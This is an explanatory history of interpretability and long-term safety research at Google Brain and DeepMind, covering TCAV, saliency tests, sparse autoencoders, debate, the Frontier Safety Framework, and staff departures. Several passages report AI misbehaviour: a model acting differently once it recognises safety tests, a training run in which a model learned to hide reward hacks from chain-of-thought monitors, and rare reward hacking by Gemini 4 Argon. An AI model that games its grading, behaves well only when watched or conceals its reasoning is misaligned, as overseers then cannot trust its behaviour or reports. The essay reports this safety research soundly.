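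Feature visualization shows what a neuron responds to, but not how its response affects the network's answer. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, combined feature visualization with an estimate of each neuron's effect on the answer, calculated by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's score rises with that activation. Given a photograph of a Labrador retriever, a user could see where in the picture a floppy-ear detector had fired and how much it had added to the score for "Labrador retriever". A layer has too many neurons to inspect one by one, so the researchers also grouped neurons that tended to fire together on the image.

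They also had long-term safety in mind. They proposed that people could give a model feedback on how it reaches decisions, so that it learns to make the right ones for the right reasons. They also warned that a model trained this way might learn only to look right in the interface. In the acknowledgements, they thanked Amodei, Christiano, Brown and Olsson for conversations about interpretability and safety. Brain therefore did slightly more work on long-term safety than a count based on the five problems indicates, and Olah took this part of the work with him when he left.

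### Where the authors went

Ludwig Schubert, a co-author of both articles, was at OpenAI by March 2019. Shan Carter, who worked on the second, was there a year later, when *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) came out. All six of its authors were at OpenAI, and three of them had worked on *Building Blocks*. The article argued that the connections between neurons contain algorithms that people can read, and it became one of the founding works of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's parts and how they work together.

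Arvind Satyanarayan had been a visiting researcher, so Google would probably have lost him anyway. Alexander Mordvintsev stayed, and his contributions make it hard to credit the whole line of research to Olah. According to the articles' contribution notes, he wrote the code behind all the experiments in *Feature Visualization* and had the earliest versions of many ideas in *Building Blocks*. By 2020, however, he had turned to neural cellular automata, grids of simple cells that learn to grow into a picture. Google had kept him but still lost the research programme. The main thing that left with Olah seems to have been the wish to use feature visualizations to work out how a whole network functions.

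Google and OpenAI published one more large piece of this work together. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extended feature visualization from single neurons to combinations of neurons that fire together. The researchers collected a network's activations on a large number of images, arranged similar ones near each other on a map, averaged those in each grid cell, and generated a picture for each average. The resulting chart has regions for animal ears, plants, buildings and so on, and each cell carries the label it most supports. Olah and Schubert announced the work for OpenAI in *Introducing Activation Atlases* and thanked three co-authors at Google: Carter, Zan Armstrong and Ian Johnson. Carter (2019) announced it for Google.

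The atlas shows that former colleagues kept working together after Olah changed employers. It is weaker evidence that Google kept the research going, because it came out only about four months after Olah announced his move, so the group had probably begun it while they all worked at Google. Carter had also joined OpenAI within a year.

### Measuring whether a network uses a human concept

Kim's line of research was well under way before Olah left. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV measures how much a concept matters to a network's output, such as how much stripes matter when it recognises zebras, even if nobody trained the network to recognise stripes.

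The user first collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures; in one test, 30 pictures of each concept were enough. The user then runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. A simple classifier learns to separate the striped set from the random set with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

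The next step is to take a photograph x of a zebra and ask how quickly the network's zebra score, h, would change if the layer's activations moved slightly in the direction v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations on the photograph, and ∇h is how the score changes with each activation. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photographs for which S(x) is positive.

Suppose the layer has two neurons and the direction for stripes is v = (0.6, 0.8). For four zebra photographs, ∇h is (2, 1), (0.5, 1), (1, −0.5) and (−1, 0.5). S, the dot product of ∇h and v, is then 2.0, 1.1, 0.2 and −0.2. Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A value of 0.2 counts the same as 2.0, so the TCAV score measures how often a concept raises the class score but not by how much.

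Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a direction, so Kim and colleagues repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. Among the concepts that passed, stripes mattered for zebras and red for fire engines, as expected. The concept "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", a bias nobody had introduced deliberately.

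The group then tested TCAV where they knew roughly what the right answer was. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a one-word caption written on each picture, sometimes the wrong one. Removing the captions showed whether a network had been relying on the picture or the caption, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. The group also asked 50 people to work out the same thing from saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. People were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

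The team applied TCAV to a network that graded an eye disease in diabetic patients and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV indicated that, for the mild grade, the network was giving weight to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with more serious disease. The doctor the team consulted said she would like to tell the model to give it less weight.

This research aims to learn less about a network than Olah's did. TCAV can only find concepts that somebody thinks to test for, so it would miss a dangerous pattern of reasoning that nobody had imagined. But its results are numbers that others can check, and using it requires little expertise in machine learning. The two groups were on good terms. Kim's group used Olah's code to make pictures of its concept directions, and *Building Blocks* noted the similarity between the two approaches.

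### Testing the heatmaps

In October 2018, around the time Olah was leaving, Adebayo, Gilmer, Kim and others at Brain published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which may be Google's most useful interpretability result of the period. Saliency maps were popular, and researchers tended to judge them by eye. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, it seemed to be a good explanation. *Sanity Checks* tested whether the maps depended on the network at all.

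They used two tests. In the first, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top down, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that explains the network ought to change completely. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training data and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has learned nothing useful about the relation between pictures and labels, so its maps should not resemble those of a network trained on the correct labels.

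Some popular methods failed. The maps from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when every weight was random. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed. Others, such as Integrated Gradients, gave a mixed result that is more worrying in practice. The positive and negative values in its map became scrambled almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers, but a person could still make out the bird. The researchers found that the failing methods' maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in a picture without using a trained network.

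A saliency map can therefore look convincing because the photograph has clear outlines, regardless of what the network is doing. Anyone using such a map to look for a hidden fault in a model would learn nothing. Other researchers adopted the tests, and seven years later *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the weight-scrambling test to check a new kind of image classifier.

Goodfellow, a co-author, left for Apple in 2019. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, later went to Harvard, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) lists him there. Kim's line of research therefore lost people too, though not to OpenAI or Anthropic.

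### Concepts in a chess program

The TCAV paper ended by suggesting that concept methods might help people improve at tasks that a network does better than any person. Kim pursued this idea with DeepMind, using its program AlphaZero, which had learned superhuman chess by playing against itself.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reported that many human chess concepts could be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although it was never trained on human games. Many became predictable around the point in training when its knowledge of openings was developing fastest. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) then looked for concepts that people did not already have. The researchers extracted candidate concepts from the network, chose chess positions that illustrated them, and gave the positions to four top grandmasters, who got better at solving them.

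These papers fall between the two lines of research. Like Olah, the researchers looked inside a network for ideas that nobody had named, but they did not try to trace how AlphaZero computes a move. The papers also show that Brain's interpretability researchers were working with DeepMind well before the 2023 merger.

### The return of mechanistic interpretability

Reverse-engineering returned to Google in 2023, when a DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda began sustained work on it. Nanda had worked on Olah's team at Anthropic and learned the subject partly from him. In April 2024 the DeepMind team published its first progress update, in a format inspired by Anthropic's monthly updates. In it, the team gave its two main goals, both concerning sparse autoencoders, a method that Anthropic researchers, including Olah, had made popular the previous autumn.

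Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve the problem of the neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars. The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. In the notation of *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of numbers,

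c = ReLU(Mx + b)

where M and b are learned and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. It then tries to rebuild x from c. Training rewards it for rebuilding x accurately while keeping nearly all of c at zero. The hope is that each entry in c will then stand for one concept that a person can recognise.

Training sparse autoencoders for every layer of a language model costs more than most universities can afford, so Google did it and gave the results away. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released sparse autoencoders for all layers of two of Google's open Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) covered the whole Gemma 3 family, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It added transcoders, which imitate the calculation that part of the network performs and so help researchers follow a chain of steps from one layer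 to the next. Although Google lost the people who built the field's tools in 2018, it was a leading supplier of such tools by 2024.

### The move away from sparse autoencoders

The team had begun to doubt the method well before the second release. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting when a user is asking a chatbot for something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts, then tried them on a different set, which included tricks for getting round a model's safety training that were not in the training prompts.

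The team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction in the network's activations from labelled examples. The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector using a single entry from the sparse autoencoder could not even fit the training data. One using about 20 entries could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoders did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as differences in formatting between harmful and harmless prompts. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which Nanda co-wrote, found that simpler methods could do that too.

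A linear probe is essentially the first half of TCAV. Kim's group had not invented it, and the comparison favours it somewhat, because a probe needs labelled examples of the thing one is looking for and a sparse autoencoder does not. Still, the kind of tool that Google's surviving line of research had relied on since 2017 beat sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent two years developing. The team's approach also resembles the saliency tests, where Brain researchers had compared a fashionable method with a much cruder one and found that the fashionable method added little.

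The team had already given sparse autoencoders lower priority when Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a broader change in December 2025. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working directly on safety problems and measuring its progress on practical tasks. The paper described progress on complete reverse-engineering, by the team and by others, as disappointing. Its main example of the practical approach came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in certain safety tests, partly because it recognised that they were tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

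The critique *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that this standard selects for the wrong work. If every project has to beat methods that don't look inside the model, the projects that survive will be those that improve a score, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The objection has some force, since a detector for harmful requests doesn't explain why a model would comply with one. But the team had spent much of 2024 improving its autoencoders on technical measures, and afterwards could not tell how useful the improvements were. Without some outside test, it could not check whether it had understood the model correctly.

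Nanda still leads the team. According to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the work now includes detecting deception and monitoring deployed systems, with less basic science than before. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted its priorities substantially towards research likely to help safety within about 18 months.

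### A gap, or a change of branch?

Google may have stopped doing mechanistic interpretability for several years because the people who did it had left. Or it may have just switched to other kinds of interpretability research, and done as much overall as before.

The dates count against the second reading. Both TCAV and the saliency tests were finished or nearly finished before Olah left, so they cannot have replaced his work. Google had two strong lines of interpretability research in early 2018 and one by 2020. Kim's line would have had to grow enough to make up the difference, and the chess papers, though good, came three and five years later. The gap in reverse-engineering lasted three years if the first chess paper counts as ending it, or five if only the work of Nanda's team does.

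The departures are also more likely to have caused the gap here than in Amodei's case. Olah had a team at Brain, working software and, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Blocks*, a supportive environment. *Zoom In* had six authors, three of whom had been at Google two years earlier. If those three had stayed, they would probably have done something similar there, though without the three co-authors Olah found at OpenAI.

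The gap's effect on Google is harder to judge. The researchers who left published their methods, so DeepMind's team could start from them in 2023 without having done the earlier work, and by 2025 it had concluded that complete reverse-engineering was unlikely to be worth the effort. On that view, Google missed some years of research that it would later have scaled back anyway. But the team reached that conclusion by testing ideas that Olah and others had developed elsewhere, so it still needed someone to do the earlier work.

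The conclusion may also be wrong. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of it came from the late layers of InceptionV1, the Google image classifier that *Feature Visualization* had examined under the name GoogLeNet. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. Cammarata reports that at least 99% of last-layer neurons do make sense in a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to its design. If that holds for other networks, researchers could have kept studying neurons directly, as Olah's group was doing at Brain in 2017, and this work, which Google dropped, was more promising than Google's own team now believes.

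## DeepMind's safety team before and after the 2023 merger

Unlike Google Brain, DeepMind had a long-term safety team, which it set up in 2016, the year Amodei left Brain. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, was interested in AGI safety before the team existed, when only a couple of small institutes worked on it. He was still the team's executive sponsor in 2025.

Google owned both labs, so DeepMind's team may have made up for much of what Brain lost. It could do that for research just by publishing good work, but making Google's products safer also required influence over what people in California were building, and the team seems to have had little before the merger.

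### Departures from DeepMind

DeepMind lost well-known safety researchers too. Jan Leike, lead author on *AI Safety Gridworlds* and DeepMind's 2018 plan for scalable oversight, had moved to OpenAI by early 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2024. Irving came from OpenAI and led one of DeepMind's two safety teams before leaving for the UK government's AI institute. Vladimir Mikulik led DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability work before Nanda did. He had left by April 2025, when *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) set out the team's overall plan and noted that he had contributed while at DeepMind.

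In each case someone else carried on the work. By 2022 DeepMind had an Alignment team under Rohin Shah, who had arrived in late 2020, and a Scalable Alignment team under Irving. Shah's team looked for ways to stop an AI system from knowingly acting against its designers' wishes, and ran many small projects at once. Irving's team ran fewer projects and tried the most promising ideas on DeepMind's largest language models.

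Researchers on Shah's team had about as much freedom as people at Brain. Anyone could start a project by persuading a manager it was worth doing and finding enough colleagues to join. But they also had to explain how each project would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. Nothing suggests that Brain asked its robustness researchers for such an explanation, though some could have given a good one.

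The history of debate, the oversight method Irving had proposed at OpenAI, shows how much difference a standing team can make. In theory, if both AI debaters play perfectly, a human judge who can do only a modest amount of checking can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But real AI systems do not play perfectly. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard parts and hide a mistake in one of them, and the honest debater may know that something is wrong without being able to find it.

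After Irving left, the team published a version of debate meant to deal with this trick. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) explains that the honest debater now gives each part of the argument a probability of being true, instead of having to find the mistake. The dishonest debater then has to say which probability is unreasonable. If it has made its own argument impossible to follow, it can't do that either.

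Experiments with debate have been less encouraging. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reported tests in which one language model judged debates between others. When the debaters had information that the judge lacked, the judge did significantly worse after a debate than when it was given the information directly. When they had no such advantage, a weak judge did no better with a debate than without one. The tests found only limited evidence that better debaters made the judge much more accurate, which is necessary for debate to work on very capable systems. The team thought the problem was the judges rather than the arguments, so it planned to train better judges. Debate still took most of the oversight group's effort in 2026.

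Irving brought debate research to DeepMind, and it continued after he left, whereas Brain's reverse-engineering research ended within about eighteen months of Olah's move. DeepMind's team also kept some of its early members. *AI Safety Gridworlds* had eight authors in 2017, and three of them, Legg, Victoria Krakovna and Tom Everitt, also co-wrote the 2025 plan. Having a dedicated team probably explains part of this continuity, and DeepMind's stated aim of building AGI must have helped as well.

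### How many people

The best figures for the team's size come from August 2024. Shah said then that anything between 30 and 50 people was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by a further 37% in 2024 up to that point. Dividing back gives its size at the start of 2023, shortly before the merger:

30 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 16 and 50 / (1.39 × 1.37) ≈ 26

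At the start of 2024 the team would have had about 22 to 36 people. The only whole-number sizes consistent with this range that come close to fitting both growth percentages are 23, then 32, then 44, and even those require rounding 37.5% down. These sizes are a guess, because Shah used an arbitrary boundary to calculate the growth and may have counted part-time staff as fractions.

*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, from 2022, is consistent with these figures but does not make them more precise. Eight people rated a list of reasons to expect AGI to end in catastrophe. They were only part of one of the two teams, so DeepMind had more than eight long-term safety researchers that year.

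Even 16 people would have been a large group for this field. OpenAI's safety team had about six in November 2018, and only three Google researchers had co-written Brain's 2016 safety agenda.

Shah's count excludes much of Google's safety work, including work on the safety of current products and on adversarial robustness, Brain's strongest subject. It therefore measures long-term safety research fairly well but hardly reflects safety research more broadly.

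No newer headcount seems to be available, and neither of the team's public updates of July 2026 gives one. The 2025 plan lists 30 authors, 23 of them core contributors, but this is not a reliable measure of the team's size, because some worked on security or policy and not everyone on a team signs every paper. The team was hiring across all its areas in the summer of 2026, so it may well have grown.

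### What came over from Brain

In April 2023 Google combined Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The merged lab kept DeepMind's existing safety team, and no long-term safety group appears to have come over from Brain. The evidence about Brain's staff and papers shows no such group, and members of the current team say it grew out of DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams.

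Some Brain researchers did move into safety. Alex Irpan, the second author of the 2025 plan, had worked on robotics at Brain. Other transfers from Brain could account for some of the team's growth in 2023, since the percentages don't separate transfers from outside hires. Brain's specialists in robustness and privacy also joined the merged lab, but most of their work fell outside the safety team as Shah defined it. Carlini, one of the best known of these specialists, left for Anthropic in 2025.

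Google also reorganised its work on responsible AI, which deals mainly with unfairness and other harms from current systems. In early 2024 it split up its Responsible Innovation team, which had checked projects against the company's AI principles, and moved most of its staff to Trust and Safety, the department that handles abuse of Google's products. That April, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the people building the models. These changes probably expanded the merged lab's broad safety research but added little to its long-term work.

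By August 2024 Anca Dragan, a robotics professor from Berkeley, ran an organisation with three parts. The AGI Safety and Alignment team handled severe risks from advanced AI. Gemini Safety trained Google's current models to behave safely. A smaller group, Voices of All in Alignment, studied how to align AI with people who hold different values. In the job advertisement *Research Scientist, Gemini Safety*, Google DeepMind places the role in Mountain View and describes the team as accountable for how the latest Gemini models behave on safety and fairness.

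The long-term safety team also spread to California. In 2022 DeepMind's two alignment teams expected new staff to move to London. By February 2025 most roles could be based in San Francisco, Mountain View or London, and *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) says most people would be most productive in San Francisco or London. This change matters for judging the earlier departures. If the team's jobs were already all in London in 2016, a Brain researcher who wanted to work on long-term safety with like-minded colleagues could join OpenAI without leaving the Bay Area, but would have had to move to London to do so within Google.

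### What the team does for Gemini

For most of its history, the team avoided Gemini's immediate problems because they took a lot of effort and the researchers thought them a poor guide to the risks of future systems. Shah and Farquhar report that this has changed. They now expect the first AI systems that greatly speed up AI research to resemble current models, so methods that align today's Gemini may also work on those systems. A new subteam, Deep Alignment, works with Gemini's developers to get such methods into the released models. Farquhar and Shah concede that the focus on future systems probably made the team slow to take up useful work on present ones.

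The team influences the company most directly through the Frontier Safety Framework, which Google first published in May 2024. Google describes it as a set of protocols for severe risks from powerful models, built around thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Each threshold marks a point at which a model could do serious harm without extra precautions, for example by substantially helping someone plan a cyberattack. Google tests its models for signs that they are nearing a threshold. If a model is nearing one, the framework indicates how well Google should protect it from theft and what safeguards Google should use.

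Shah and colleagues acknowledged that the first version contained no firm commitments. They replied that the science was young and that what mattered was whether the work got done, and they pointed to the tests they had run on Gemini 1.5. That answer is reasonable while a company is doing the work, but if the company stops, outsiders have little to hold it to. Google did not publish its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro until April 2025, weeks after releasing the model. In *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Kahn and Nolan quoted a governance expert who called the report "meager".

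The second version gave much more detail on which precautions go with which level of danger, and added a section on misalignment, where the threat comes from the model's own aims. According to Shah and Farquhar, no other company had such a section at the time. The third version added harmful manipulation, and version 3.1 added lower thresholds for less severe risks. The team did much of this work alone in 2024, but by 2026 many groups across Google were involved. The team's size therefore increasingly understates how many people at Google work on severe risks.

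Google now uses some of the team's research in its systems. The team helped build detectors that read Gemini's internal activations to catch misuse, and it worked with Google's security staff on monitors for the AI agents the company uses internally. Shah and Farquhar say that planning for the framework gave Google time to prepare the detectors, which were hard to install because they touch so many parts of the system. The evidence for this influence comes almost entirely from the team, which has an obvious interest in it, but a detector in a working product is easier to verify than a general claim of influence on the company's thinking.

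### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Much of the team's recent research concerns chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The team argues that on hard enough tasks, a monitor that reads this reasoning should be able to see what the model is doing, because the model needs the written steps to get the answer. Many researchers had dismissed chain of thought as a safety tool because models often give reasons that are not their real ones. The team replied that this happens mostly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down.

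This only works if training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid some of the penalty by not writing about shortcuts, whether or not it stopped taking them.

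Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report on a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

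Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. If the 26% rise in suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, it took 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number of silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, and the share missed by a monitor relying on the written reasoning would have risen from one in nine to more than one in three.

In a similar run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty, the model kept writing about hacks at about the same rate. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although two small runs cannot show how a much larger model would respond. Google cited the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

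Gemini may be poorly suited to this approach, however. Cheng also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any other current model at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that nobody knew this at its release because no test for it existed yet. The team is preparing for the method to fail, and Farquhar and Shah expect to work more on models whose reasoning people can no longer monitor.

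The accident is one of many items in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which also covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and has a separate chapter on loss of control. According to the report, the model automates some parts of AI research but does not significantly speed up the whole process. Dragan and Popa also report that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, a behavior known as reward hacking. Reward hacking was a heading in a 2016 Brain paper, and by 2026 Google was measuring it in its own models and basing training decisions partly on the results.

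### Did Google rely on DeepMind?

For research, Google had little need for a second long-term safety team at Brain because it already had one at DeepMind in London. DeepMind's team took up four of the five problems in "Concrete Problems" within about eighteen months and had its own plan for scalable oversight by 2018, so a similar team at Brain would have duplicated some of this work. The exception is interpretability. DeepMind did little reverse-engineering until shortly before the merger, so it did not fill the gap Olah left.

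There is no sign that anyone at Google decided to leave safety research to DeepMind, though "relied on" suggests that someone did. The labs ran separately, and DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence from Google before the talks failed in 2021. Those negotiations would have given Google reason to worry if it had been planning to depend on DeepMind for safety research.

DeepMind's team was also poorly placed to work on the safety of Brain's models. Its 2022 description of its work mentions close ties with DeepMind's own language, ethics and strategy teams, and names only DeepMind models. Google's main language models at the time, LaMDA and PaLM, came from Brain and other parts of Google Research. Researchers there could read DeepMind's papers, but DeepMind's team worked in a different division, an ocean away, and had no evident responsibility for what Brain released.

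A long-term safety team would have been most useful at Brain, working beside the people who trained those models. It is uncertain whether Amodei and Olah would have built one if they had stayed, but nobody at Brain did after they left. Google had nothing like it until the 2023 merger put DeepMind's safety team in the same lab as the developers of Gemini.

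## What researchers inside Google have said

Not everyone who went through the merger thought it had helped safety research. When Nicholas Carlini left for Anthropic in March 2025, he published a shortened version of the document he had sent his colleagues to explain why. He wrote that Brain was "by far, the best place to go" in 2018 to do research in an open environment, but that by 2025 he no longer believed DeepMind's leadership supported the kind of security and privacy research he liked to do.

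First-hand accounts like this one can explain why people left and what got in the way of their work, which headcounts and lists of papers cannot. They are much worse at showing how much research a company lost.

### Getting a paper approved

Google's researchers need the company's approval before they submit a paper. Carlini said that approval had become considerably harder to get since he joined, and he blamed two disagreements with DeepMind's leadership. He thought findings about security flaws should be public by default, because the field has a lot to learn and little time, and that scientists should write papers for other scientists, without publicity language or legal hedging. He said he had managed to publish only by forcing papers through, "regardless of what the rules say". He had no complaint about his colleagues or day-to-day managers, who had supported him.

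Carlini's publication list doesn't show this, as he pointed out himself. Counts of Google's safety papers include the ones he pushed through, but not any that less stubborn or less famous colleagues gave up on. The number of abandoned papers, if any, is unknown. Carlini also kept the details of his complaints inside Google, so outsiders can't judge whether the leadership had good reasons in particular cases. It may have had some, since an attack that extracts private text from ChatGPT might also work on Gemini, and a company would reasonably want to fix its own model before publishing the method.

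Carlini linked the change to the merger, but it may have begun earlier. Less than two years after the merger, he wrote that approval had become harder over "the past several years". Google's best-known fight over a paper also happened before the merger.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who led Google's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, left the company after a dispute over a paper on large language models. The paper dealt with racial bias in these models, and Google was already using one in its search engine, according to Fortune (2020). Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. By her account, as reported by DatacenterDynamics, she refused to do so without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after a suitable time. Google told her that it could not meet her demands, accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her accounts. The two sides disagree mainly about what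 to call these events. Gebru says Google fired her, while Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said she had offered to resign.

Dean gave Google's side in an email to staff, which Platformer published in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean said Google normally requires two weeks for internal review, but Gebru shared the paper only a day before the deadline, Columbia Journalism Review reports. The paper was then submitted before reviewers had commented. A team of reviewers later decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication", partly because it ignored too much relevant research. Gebru objected to an extra layer of approval that let a privileged person block a paper "with zero conversation".

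A two-week notice period is unremarkable, and most companies would check a paper for trade secrets, but conference reviewers normally judge whether a paper ignores relevant research. By Dean's own account, Google was judging its researchers' science more than two years before the merger. Carlini later complained about similar interference. He and Gebru worked on different subjects and left in very different circumstances, so their accounts together make it more credible that paper approval was a real obstacle than either would alone.

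More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter protesting Gebru's exit, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). An engineering director resigned after 16 years at the company, according to AI News (2021). Google dismissed Mitchell in 2021. Dean later apologized to staff for how he had handled the matter. Google also said it would grade executives on diversity goals and expand its human resources staff, according to NDTV.

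Losing both leaders within a few months probably hurt the ethical AI team, but nobody seems to have compared its output before and after they left. The team studied unfair and biased systems, so any loss was to safety research in the broad sense. If Google's work on bias did decline after 2021, the dispute over this paper would be a more likely cause than Amodei's and Olah's departures years earlier.

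### A campaign against a Pentagon contract

Alex Turner spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team and resigned in June 2026 over a Pentagon contract, not over limits on research. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses of their models, with no ban on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes months of trying to keep Google from agreeing.

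Turner wrote a 25-page proposal, with contract language and ways of overseeing how the military used the models, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some of their junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. Turner also had lunch with Dean, Google's chief scientist, and hoped Dean would threaten to resign. Dean had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and he had signed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit after it refused the Pentagon's terms. Google signed its agreement in April anyway. Turner found out from a group chat because Google had not announced the deal internally.

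Turner saw much of this directly, including the lack of response to the proposal, but was guessing that Dean never threatened to resign. Turner reasoned that a threat from someone so valuable would have won at least one binding restriction. That doesn't follow, because the Pentagon might have rejected every restriction, or Google might have let Dean go. Dean left in August to found a start-up, as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), but no public evidence connects the departure to the contract.

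Google does not seem to have answered Turner directly. The nearest thing to an answer is a memo telling staff that Google "proudly" works with the US military and plans to continue (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts say this wording is not enforceable against the Pentagon.

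Google had a stronger reply to a 2024 letter from DeepMind staff about military contracts. A spokesperson told TIME that Google's cloud contract with the Israeli government was not directed at classified work or at military work relevant to weapons. Google could not use that defence for the Pentagon agreement, which covers classified networks.

Some of Turner's colleagues agreed with the criticism. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" while still working there (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). René Mayrhofer, a security director for Android, resigned (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, said the company had encouraged worried staff to trust its leaders (IBTimes UK, *'Incredibly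 Ashamed'*). She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids, and resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Of the three who resigned, only Turner was on DeepMind's safety team, which had 30 to 50 members in 2024. The team may not have lost much of Turner's time because of the contract. Kanchwala, in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, quotes Turner as saying that the resignation would probably have come a few months later without it. Turner had no job lined up, so an offer from a competitor does not explain the timing.

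### How much influence insiders have

Turner's account is more useful as evidence about employees' influence. Some employees told themselves they should stay at Google to steer it, and Turner replied, "What steering?" Turner argued that if senior people who had signed a pledge could not get one binding restriction into this contract, they were unlikely to get one anywhere else.

If that is right, Google probably lost little influence of this kind when Amodei and Olah left. Dean and Hassabis were far more senior than either had been, and the contract still went through. Amodei did refuse the Pentagon's terms in 2026, but he did so as the head of Anthropic. A Google researcher with the same convictions could have done little more than Turner did.

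But the contract was an unusually hard test of safety researchers' influence. The US government had just labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk for refusing, which gave Google a strong reason to agree. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Safety researchers could have very little influence over a military contract but a good deal over how Google tests a model or monitors its AI agents, where the company has less to lose by listening to them.

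DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Google was preparing to move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Employees also worried about losing access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*.

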